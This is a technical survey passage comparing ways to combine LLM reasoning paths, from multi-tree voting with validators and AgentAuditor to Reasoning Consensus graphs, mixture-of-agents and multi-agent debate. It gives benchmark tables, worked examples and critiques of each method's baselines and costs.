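A tree search usually returns the one path its evaluator scored highest, so a single bad rating near the root can decide the answer. Voting across several separate searches can correct such an error. The developer then has to choose which finished paths to include in the vote and how much weight to give each.

### Several trees, a validator and a vote

*Improving LLM Reasoning with Multi-Agent Tree-of-Thought Validator Agent*, by Fatemeh Haji and colleagues, describes the scheme closest to the phrase "Tree-of-Thought consensus". Several agents each search their own tree. At every level, a state evaluator scores the proposed steps, and the agent continues only from the best one. In the experiments, each tree had two levels and a width of five. Each agent made about 20 model calls per question, which is consistent with ten proposals and ten ratings.

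A validator then reads each finished path separately. It checks whether the logic holds together, whether the stated facts are true and whether the path answers the whole question. It returns $V_i = 1$ to accept path $i$ or $V_i = 0$ to reject it, and the accepted paths vote:

$$S^* = \arg\max_S \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,\mathbb{1}(S_i = S)$$

Here $S_i$ is the answer of path $i$ and $N$ is the number of agents. If no answer has a majority of the accepted votes, the agents search again with the validator's comments in their prompts. The rounds continue until one answer has a majority or the system reaches a fixed limit.

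Suppose five agents work on the tank question. Three answer 20 minutes, and two give the correct answer, 19. A plain vote returns 20. If the validator accepts both correct paths and rejects two of the wrong ones, 19 wins by two votes to one. If it rejects only one wrong path, the vote is tied at two each and a new round begins.

A rejected path counts as an abstention, so the validator has to be selective enough to change which answer leads. With many agents, the formula favours the answer whose probability times acceptance rate is largest. In the tank example, the second model gives 20 half the time and the correct answer, 19, 30% of the time. The validator's acceptance rate for correct paths must therefore be more than 5/3 of its rate for paths that end in 20. Acceptance rates of 90% and 50% are just enough (27% against 25%), but with 90% and 60% the wrong answer still leads (27% against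 30%).

Haji and colleagues tested the scheme on 500 random questions from GSM8K:

| Model | Answer without steps (%) | One chain (%) | One tree (%) | Several trees with validator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 94.8 |

The gains over one tree are 8.8, 0.6, 8.8 and 2.0 points. Their mean is 5.05, but the abstract reports 5.6. The 0.6-point gain amounts to three questions. These are historical results from 2024 models, and two of the four models already scored above 90% on the benchmark without writing any steps.

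The comparison also omits the most important baseline, self-consistency. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, one tree used about 4,000 tokens per question and one chain used 256, so a tree used as many tokens as about 16 chains. On GPT-4o mini, the figures were 10,600 and 341, or about 31 chains. Each further agent adds another tree. Haji and colleagues do not give the number of agents, but three on GPT-3.5 Turbo would use as many tokens as about 47 chains, before counting the validator's calls.

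A vote over that many chains might have done as well. The whole validator scheme added 16.2 points over one chain for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a vote over 40 paths added 17.9 for PaLM, which started from a lower score. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. There is also no result for several trees voting without a validator, so the validator's own contribution is unknown.

Haji and colleagues also read the reasoning trees and criticized their fixed size. The required depth added unnecessary steps on easy problems, which sometimes led to errors, and the search stopped too early on hard ones.

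### When a validator helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Their setting is simpler than a vote: one model, the solver, keeps writing solutions until another, the verifier, accepts one. They measure the benefit as verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. If the solver is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then

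$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} - p$$

If a solver is right 70% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones, 84% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 14 points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 2.4 points.

The formula can overestimate the gain when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver always succeeds on half the questions and never on the rest. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the formula predicts a gain of 19 points, but resampling cannot change the solver's 50% accuracy. In tests with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, the predicted gain still tracked the measured one well.

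The gain depended strongly on which model checked the solutions. It was smallest when a model checked its own solutions, slightly larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Strong solvers were more likely to accept a wrong solution when they or another model in their family had written it. Even among pairs from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

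Recent reasoning models may gain little more from checking themselves because they already do so while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. A developer who adds a validator to several tree searches should therefore take it from a different model family, though it will probably help less on factual questions than it did on GSM8K.

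### Adding up the scores of branches

A tree contains more finished paths than the one it returns. Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, let all the finished branches of a single tree count. Their search keeps the three best of ten continuations at each step. The scores come from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the text looks like step-by-step reasoning. When the branches are complete, each answer receives the sum of their final scores:

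$$\text{Value}(A) = \sum_{R\,:\,\text{answer}(R) = A} S(R)$$

Three branches that each score 0.4 thus beat one branch that scores 1.0. The score is a log-odds, so it can be negative and count against the branch's own answer, as a calibrated weight can. The odds concern the style of the text, not directly the correctness of the answer.

Wang and Xu compared the sum with two other ways to choose from the same branches. These are the GSM8K results:

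| Model | Best single branch (%) | Plain vote (%) | Summed scores (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.84 | 39.21 | 38.18 | 85.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.52 | 19.21 | 20.62 | 79.65 |
| Phi-1.5 | 21.72 | 36.21 | 37.38 | 84.33 |

The sum clearly beat picking the single best branch. It also beat the plain vote in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The exception is Mistral on GSM8K, for which Wang and Xu gave 40.18% in an earlier version of the paper. That figure would put the sum ahead there too. Either figure is more than 40 points below coverage, so the scores recover only a small part of what the tree contains.

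Branches of one tree share their early steps, so one early mistake can produce several wrong votes. Suppose three trees each produce five finished branches for the tank question. In one tree, all five branches reach 20 because they grew from the same mistaken first step. In each of the other two, three branches reach 19 and two reach 20. If every branch votes, 20 wins by nine to six, but if each tree casts one vote for its majority answer, 19 wins by two to one. The validator scheme also gives each tree one vote, which keeps a single early mistake from counting five times.

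### Choosing which trees to run

Running every tree on every question wastes computation on the easy ones. *Mixture-of-Trees* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one shared tree and runs more only if its answer looks doubtful. The system has 12 "experts", each a role prompt such as "Algebra Expert" paired with a model. A small trained network, the gate, estimates how relevant each expert is to the question and activates at most four.

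These experts first judge the shared tree's answer without solving the problem again. If the weight of those who accept it exceeds the weight of those who reject it, the system returns that answer. Otherwise each active expert searches a tree of its own, with similar solved problems added to its prompt. If their answers conflict, the experts read one another's solutions and revise for two rounds. A weighted vote then decides, with weights

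$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j\,c_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_i$ is the gate's relevance estimate, $c_i$ the expert's confidence and $\alpha$ a setting for how much confidence counts. These weights are milder than log-odds weights. Two equally confident experts with relevance 0.9 and 0.6 have votes in the ratio 1.5 to 1. If those numbers were accuracies on a two-option question, the log-odds rule would make the ratio more than 5 to 1.

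The strongest rival in the tests was Forest-of-Thought, which here ran four trees on every question. The results for GPT-4o mini were:

| Benchmark | One chain (%) | Self-consistency (%) | One tree (%) | Forest-of-Thought (%) | Mixture-of-Trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| MATH | 70.2 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
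| MMLU | 82.0 | 83.1 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 93.9 |
| HotpotQA, multi-step factual questions | 68.1 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 81.1 |

The gain over Forest-of-Thought averaged 2.4 points across all ten combinations of two models and five benchmarks. It was only 0.7 points on GSM8K, below the 2 to 7 points claimed in the abstract. The largest gain, 6.7 points on AIME, amounts to about two problems, since AIME has 30 problems a year.

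On GSM8K, Mixture-of-Trees made 19.2 model calls per question, 41% fewer than the 32.3 made by Forest-of-Thought. A single tree made only 13.7 calls, but Mixture-of-Trees cost the same, 1.1 cents per question, because some of its experts ran on smaller models.

The baselines in the Mixture-of-Trees experiments were weaker than they look. Every method ran at temperature zero, so self-consistency was voting on nearly identical samples and gained only 0.8 points on GSM8K. Mixture-of-Trees also had a trained gate and retrieved solved examples, while the baselines got no worked examples. Wei and colleagues also describe sending hard problems to GPT-4o experts, which may have helped on AIME, where the baselines used GPT-4o mini.

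A separate test on HotpotQA measured how each shortcut affected accuracy and the number of calls per question. When all 12 experts took part in the debate, accuracy was 82.8% with 98 calls. Activating only the most relevant experts reduced calls to 34 and accuracy to 81.4%. Also stopping early when the experts accepted the first answer reduced calls to 24 and accuracy to 79.2%, presumably because the experts sometimes accepted wrong answers. Adding the specialised trees raised accuracy to 81.1% and reduced calls to 20.

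### Building the tree from finished paths

AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, reverses the order and builds its tree from finished solutions, in four steps:

1. Cut each solution into short steps and convert each step into an embedding.
2. Insert the solutions one at a time, starting from a common root. If a step is similar enough to an existing branch, merge it with that branch; otherwise start a new one.
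3. At each point where branches part, give a model called the auditor the shared steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch.
4. Follow the branch that the auditor selects, and repeat at the next split until the path ends in an answer.

The auditor judges the branches on their calculations, logic, assumptions and whether they meet the conditions of the problem. The system can also keep several branches open, so that one wrong early choice does not eliminate the correct solution. If the remaining branches reach different answers, the auditor compares them a final time.

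In one example, Kate's six friends will each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the correct order is three of each. One agent added the slices together before dividing, although the two kinds have different numbers of slices. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater. Majority voting returned a wrong answer. The auditor identified both mistakes at the points where the solutions diverged and selected the third agent's answer of six pizzas.

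The main tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with three agents that interacted for three rounds. Replacing the final vote with AgentAuditor in four existing multi-agent systems raised accuracy by about 3.2 points, averaged over those systems and four benchmarks. The gain was largest on GSM8K and AMC, a mathematics competition, at 2.9 to 5.7 points, and smallest on MMLU, at 1.0 to 2.1. It was only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5 7B, whose votes were already right on over 92% of GSM8K questions. A judge model that read the complete solutions did no better than the vote on average.

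To see where the gain came from, the researchers separated questions on which the majority was right from those on which only a minority was:

| Method | GSM8K, majority right (%) | GSM8K, only a minority right (%) | AMC, majority right (%) | AMC, only a minority right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge reading whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
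| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

AgentAuditor recovered 65% of the correct minority answers on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, but it overturned 2.7% of the correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. Whether it beats a plain vote depends on how common each case is. If the majority is right on 84 of 100 GSM8K questions and only a minority is right on nine, AgentAuditor would gain 5.9 correct answers and lose 2.3 at these rates. If the majority is right on 95 and only a minority on two, it would gain 1.3 and lose 2.6, so a plain vote would be better.

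The auditor in the main tests had also received special training, because models tend to favour the branch with more supporters even when its reasoning is worse. The researchers took questions with known answers on which the agents disagreed, and trained the auditor to prefer the branch that led to the right answer. They balanced the examples so that the number of supporters gave no clue to which branch was right. The judge model had no such training, which makes the comparison between them less fair.

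A further test on two sets of factual questions separated the effect of the tree from the effect of the training:

| Method | MuSiQue (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over three agents | 29.79 | 59.87 |
| Judge reading whole solutions | 30.45 | 58.53 |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.31 | 60.93 |
| AgentAuditor with training | 34.17 | 63.37 |

On MuSiQue and TriviaQA, the tree alone improved on the vote by 2.5 and 1.1 points respectively, and training added another 1.9 and 2.4. When the vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the correct answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. The trained auditor corrected 65% and 48% of the remaining errors, where at least one agent was right.

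The trained auditor also overturned some correct votes, so accuracy rose by less than its corrections alone would have added. On MuSiQue it corrected errors on about 7.7% of the questions, but accuracy rose only 4.4 points, so it must have overturned correct votes on about 3.3%. On TriviaQA it overturned correct votes on about 1.1%.

AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question to make the final decision, compared with 1,762 for the judge and 2,046 for solving the problem again. The agents' own solutions use the same number of tokens whichever method makes that decision.

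### Weighting steps by how many paths share them

AgentAuditor relies on a model to choose between branches. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, choose by counting, but they count steps as well as answers. A model turns each finished path into a graph that links every step to the steps it rests on. The system then merges equivalent steps across paths into one large graph and gives each merged step a weight. A fact weighs as much as the share of paths that state it. For any other step $c$,

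$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_h \phi(h)$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of paths that contain the step, $h$ ranges over the different sets of premises from which paths derived it, and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of the premises in a set. If eight of 12 paths contain a step, and its two sets of premises have average weights of 0.5 and 0.3, its weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The answers receive weights in the same way, and the heaviest wins.

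This rule can settle a tied vote. On one question about US tax law, 12 paths split six to six. The paths to the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation that only two of them contained, while the steps to the correct answer had wider support, so the correct answer won.

It can also fail, as a simplified version of the tank question shows. Suppose six of 12 paths answer 20 because they share the mistaken step that the leak runs from the start. The other six answer 19, three by treating the first four minutes separately and three by solving one equation for the whole time. If all the facts have weight 1, the mistaken step has weight 6/12 and each correct method has weight 3/12. The answer 20 then has weight 0.25, and 19 has only 0.125 because the correct paths are split between two methods.

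Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks, with three paths from each of four small open models. It was right 69.4% of the time, against 69.0% for a plain vote over the same 12 paths. Over three runs of 1,619 questions each, it corrected a wrong vote 110 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong answer 91 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On tied votes, about 5% of the total, it was right 49.4% of the time, against 40.9% for picking among the tied answers at random.

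The method did best on law, science and medicine, where it alone was right 58 times and the vote alone was right 33 times. This difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but the test counts the same question up to three times, once per run, and so overstates the certainty. Correct paths in these subjects tend to cite the same facts and rules. On stories that require weighing evidence, correct paths shared fewer steps and the method had no advantage.

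For this small gain, Reasoning Consensus used 65,100 tokens per question, compared with 15,800 for the vote. The difference is enough to generate about 37 more paths. Half of the tokens go to turning paths into graphs, which needs a stronger model than those that wrote the paths. When Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3.8-27B for this step, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.3% in one run, below the vote's 68.9%. The main results do not include Qwen3.8-27B answering the questions by itself, which would be the natural baseline because the system already has to run that model.

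To merge steps, the system groups them by embedding similarity and then asks a model whether they make the same claim. Without the model's check, accuracy fell to 67.5%, probably because steps that differ in one number or name can have very similar embeddings. AgentAuditor merges on similarity alone, so a developer who builds a tree this way should read a sample of the merged steps.

The graph may be more useful for checking an answer than for choosing one. Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 student volunteers to find the central step behind an answer and the step where two answers diverge. The students were right 82% of the time with the graphs, the same as with vote tallies and the full paths, but they needed a median of 3.4 minutes per question instead of 5.1.

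## Letting agents revise before they decide

AgentAuditor and Reasoning Consensus choose among finished solutions without changing them. Debate lets the agents change their solutions before the group decides.

### The stages of a debate

After answering alone, each agent receives the other agents' answers, usually with their reasoning, and revises its own over one or more rounds. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) used a common form of the revision prompt, which offers the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" and asks for an updated answer.

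Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write one round as

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is the response of agent $i$ after round $t$, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose previous responses it can read, including its own. In a decentralised debate every agent reads every other. In a sparse one each agent reads only a few neighbours, which saves tokens. In a centralised one a single agent collects the responses and writes the update.

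The debate ends with a decision rule. The agents can vote on their final answers, or they can talk until a required share of them accepts one answer. A judge can also decide after reading both sides' arguments, or a model can combine all the answers into a new one.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, tested a format in which one agent argues for an answer, a second argues against it and a third decides. On GPQA, Claude 3.5 scored 44.4% alone and 54.2% when it played all three roles, while Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, gained only 1.6 points. On RealWorldQA, a test of questions about photographs, Pixtral fell from 70.3% alone to 62.2% in debate.

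Part of the difficulty is that an agent may not play its role. In one example, the agent that should have opposed an answer agreed with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three models each write a trial argument for every role and score all the arguments. The model whose argument scored highest took the role. This raised GPQA accuracy to 59.2%, but it requires nine trial arguments and 27 ratings per question before the debate starts.

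### Mixture-of-agents, layer by layer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the best-known scheme in which a model writes the final answer from the others. It arranges models in layers, and text passes only forwards. In the default version, six open models answer the prompt separately. In the second layer, each of the six receives the prompt together with all six answers and writes a new one. In the third layer, a single model, the aggregator, receives the six new answers and writes the response that the user sees. That makes 13 model calls. In symbols,

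$$y_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n}\,[A_{i,j}(x_i)] + x_1, \qquad x_{i+1} = y_i$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in layer $i$, $x_1$ is the user's prompt, and the plus sign joins texts. The symbol $\bigoplus$ denotes inserting the answers into a prompt that tells the next model to combine them into one response and warns that some may be wrong.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, won 43.9% of comparisons alone and 65.1% at the end of the three layers, while GPT-4o won 57.5%. The aggregator did clearly worse when it had to select one of the six answers unchanged than when it wrote a new one. A writer can combine facts from several drafts of an essay, but there is much less to merge when the answer is a single number.

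With two layers and the same six proposers, the win rate ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model was the aggregator, which writes the final response. WizardLM, the most useful model for supplying drafts, was only third best at combining them. Drawing the drafts from different models also helped. Six drafts from six models led to a win rate of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six drafts from one model.

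A weak aggregator can also lose a good answer when it rewrites the previous layer's output. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the scheme to code for hardware design, identifies this as a main limitation. The user also has to wait for every earlier layer to finish before the first word appears.

### Voting compared with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate fixed. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an automatically generated expert role, discussed questions from six benchmarks.

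Under the three consensus rules, each agent states whether it agrees with the current solution, and the discussion ends when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them do. Under the four voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote on the proposed solutions. Depending on the rule, each agent casts one vote, ranks the solutions, approves as many as it likes, or divides up to 25 points among them. A tie leads to another round.

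| Average score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| Voting rules | 51.7 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 54.8 |
| Consensus rules | 54.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 28.4 |

Consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on the first three benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge, while voting led by 13.2 points on the other three, which test reasoning. The voting averages omit approval voting, which reached no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

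The reasoning result depends heavily on two benchmarks. Voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, and by 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Consensus did worse than a single chain on both MuSR and SQuAD. But consensus did better than voting on the SQuAD questions that the text does not answer, and stricter consensus did better still. The lead on knowledge tasks is small compared with the variation between runs, which was often two or three points.

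Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps with facts because several agents must check a statement before the group accepts it, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. But consensus took 1.42 rounds of discussion on average and voting took 3.38, so the decision rule was not the only difference between them.

In Becker's experiments, too, agents often reached a consensus within two turns, and they discussed harder questions for longer. Long discussions drifted from the task, and performance fell on every task except strategic question answering. Kaesberg and colleagues used StrategyQA, a strategic question-answering dataset, to test one to ten rounds before the vote. Accuracy fell slightly as rounds were added, apart from a jump at the tenth. When they kept three rounds and varied the number of agents from one to ten, accuracy rose slightly with more agents. They recommend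 adding agents before adding rounds.

### Keeping the answers diverse

In the default discussion, the first agent wrote a draft and the others mostly polished it. Kaesberg and colleagues tried four changes on StrategyQA and measured how similar the final answers were, on a scale where identical texts score 1:

| Method | Similarity of answers | Gain over default (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default discussion | 0.888 | 0 |
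| Every agent drafts its own answer before the discussion | 0.870 | +3.3 |
| Agents exchange no messages and see only the previous round's solutions | 0.845 | +7.4 |
| A prompt asks agents to be critical | 0.843 | +1.1 |
| Agents share reasoning but no final answers | 0.916 | −6.4 |

The second change, Collective Improvement, worked best. It works only with voting, because its agents exchange no messages and so cannot build towards one shared solution. The critical prompt made answers just as varied but helped much less, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

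Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents whether they wanted to challenge a group's final answer. On StrategyQA, agents that could read the discussion challenged the answer 60% less often than agents that saw only the solution. The agents' revisions did not improve accuracy overall.

### One correct agent among five

Exchanging reasoning can help because agents can check each other's steps, while a vote only counts their answers. Suppose five agents work on the tank question. Four treat the tank as leaking from the start and answer 20 minutes, and one correctly answers 19, so a plurality vote returns 20.

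The agents now read one another's solutions. In the correct one, the leak opens only after four minutes, so the first 60 litres arrive without loss. Any agent can check that step against the question and find its own mistake. If two of the four wrong agents switch to 19 and the correct agent keeps its answer, 19 wins by three votes to two.

The correct agent may instead change its answer to 20 because the other four agree, although they all made the same mistake. The group returns the same wrong answer as before, but the vote is now unanimous. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers would have abstained at four to one, but now it accepts 20. A validator that reads the final solutions cannot recover 19, because none of them contains it. A developer can keep 19 available by storing every agent's first answer.

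Agents are more likely to be persuaded of the correct answer when more of their peers already hold it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o agents answers from four constructed peers on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The agents ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If each of the four mistaken agents in the tank example switched independently 14% of the time, at least two would switch in about 10% of cases, even if the correct agent never yielded. If the step were so easy to check that each switched 60% of the time, that share would rise to 82%.

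Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave agents logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either, and the agents must work out which. Three agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their view after each discussion. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight.

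These gains are much larger than those in most debate studies, but the agents also had more time to reason about each character, and a stronger model broke ties. The study did not compare them with agents that spent the same effort working alone. Discussing the puzzle twice or showing agents one another's confidence did not significantly change accuracy.

A detailed argument can also spread a mistake. Hao and colleagues selected cases where an agent seemed likely to abandon a correct answer and showed it one wrong answer, either bare or with a plausible explanation:

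| Agent | Adopted the bare answer (%) | Adopted the explained answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4 | 54.4 |

The rates in ordinary debates would be lower, because the researchers chose susceptible cases. Still, the explanation increased adoption for all three models.

### How often answers turn right or wrong

An agent may change its answer simply because someone asks it to think again. Hao and colleagues measured this in a debate among five copies of GPT-4o, using 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the copies disagreed. Each agent answered again under each of three conditions: without seeing its peers' responses, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. In 37% of the 5,200 cases, an agent changed its answer without seeing any peer's response.

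The table separates these changes from the ones that needed peers. The second row includes only agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, and the third only those that also kept it after seeing the bare answers.

| What led to the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Adopting a peer's answer without reasoning | 295 | 349 | 316 |
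| Adopting a peer's answer with its reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Corrections slightly outnumber new errors in the second row, but an agent can adopt a correct answer only if a peer has one. Of the 1,811 wrong agents that kept their answer when alone, 891 had no correct peer. Of the other 920, 349 (38%) switched to the correct answer. Of the 1,466 correct agents that kept their answer when alone, 295 (20%) switched to a wrong one. After adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer, the rates were 33% and 24%. Exchange therefore favours the correct answer when an agent in the group has found it.

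This advantage did not appear in the group's answers. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote over the agents' first answers was right 76.22% of the time. The vote was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after a full exchange of reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected 107 wrong group answers but turned 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. A prompt that encouraged agents likely to change their answers to think independently reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones and did not detectably improve accuracy.

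The effect of debate varies with the team. Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds of debate among three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Debate was less accurate than a vote over the agents' first answers in 21 of 30 pairings of team and benchmark, including every team on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was on the same benchmark, where a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

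In those debates, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A correct agent was most likely to change its answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the harmful changes and sometimes increased them.

Agents that start in a wrong majority usually stay wrong. In the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues used, agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. From a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, only 3.6%.

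An agent that joins the majority may change only its stated answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of such agents and found that, in all four models studied, they still represented the intermediate fact behind their own earlier answer. A unanimous final round may therefore overstate how far the agents agree. Whether the prompt repeats an agent's first answer can also strongly affect whether it joins the majority. For one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, hiding that answer from the agent raised the rate of joining from 8% to 89%.

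### Why voting after a debate can be worse than voting before it

Choi and colleagues compared debates among five agents with a plain vote over the same agents' first answers. These are averages over seven benchmarks for decentralised debate:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Vote without debate | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.77 | 69.29 |
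| Three rounds | 71.12 | 67.88 |
| Five rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |

With Qwen, voting beat two rounds of debate overall only because of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods were almost level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how beliefs spread. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If all five agents start with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the next round are correct, so the new probability is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), still 60%.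 A particular debate may move towards or away from the truth, but the expected probability does not change, which makes the process a martingale.

Under this model, discussion can make a group less accurate by removing the independence that makes voting useful. If five agents discuss until they all agree and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the group is right 60% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a vote among five independent agents.

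The model assumes that agents only count answers and never judge the reasoning. Debate is supposed to help through that judging, so the model cannot show that debate must fail. Hao and colleagues' individual agents scored 42.2% when they reconsidered alone and 45.9% after a full exchange, which suggests that some judging does take place.

To estimate how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to prevent any agent from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, six points above the plain vote. A practical version let agents keep any answer that matched the majority. It reached 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

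### When to overturn a majority after a debate

If agents still disagree after a debate, the minority may be right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, 686 questions ended in a two-to-one split, and the dissenting agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Choosing the minority answer in those 175 cases would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

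The majority was right in the other 511 splits, nearly three times as often as the minority. So a sign that the minority is right, such as a new argument the others have not answered, justifies a reversal only if it is at least about three times as common when the minority is right as when it is wrong.

He and colleagues first had GPT-4o read the debates and decide whether to overrule the majority. It corrected 70 wrong answers but changed 94 correct ones to wrong, so accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. They then trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents changed position and how much support each side's arguments received. The classifier overturned the majority only when its estimated probability that the minority was right passed a high threshold. It corrected 39 wrong answers and changed nine correct ones to wrong, which raised accuracy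 by 1.71 percentage points.

Much of that gain came from GSM8K, where all 11 of the classifier's reversals were right. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, which probably inflates the result. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. The classifier needs several hundred labelled debates for training, and it can't help when the correct agent has already abandoned its answer.

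## Choosing how many paths or agents to use

Each extra path takes about as much computation as the one before it, but how much it helps depends on how the scheme picks its final answer. Every new path can improve the result if a checker recognises correct answers, whereas voting stops improving once the leading answer is stable, which may take only a few paths.

### Coverage and selection

Bay and Yearick used the answers that Brown and colleagues had stored, with 10,000 paths per problem, to compare coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct path) with the accuracy of a plurality vote. On GSM8K, a single path from Llama 3 8B was right 77% of the time. Coverage reached practically 100% with 10,000 paths, but the vote levelled off at 87%. For Llama 3 70B, a single path was right 93% of the time, coverage again reached 100% and the vote levelled off at 97%.

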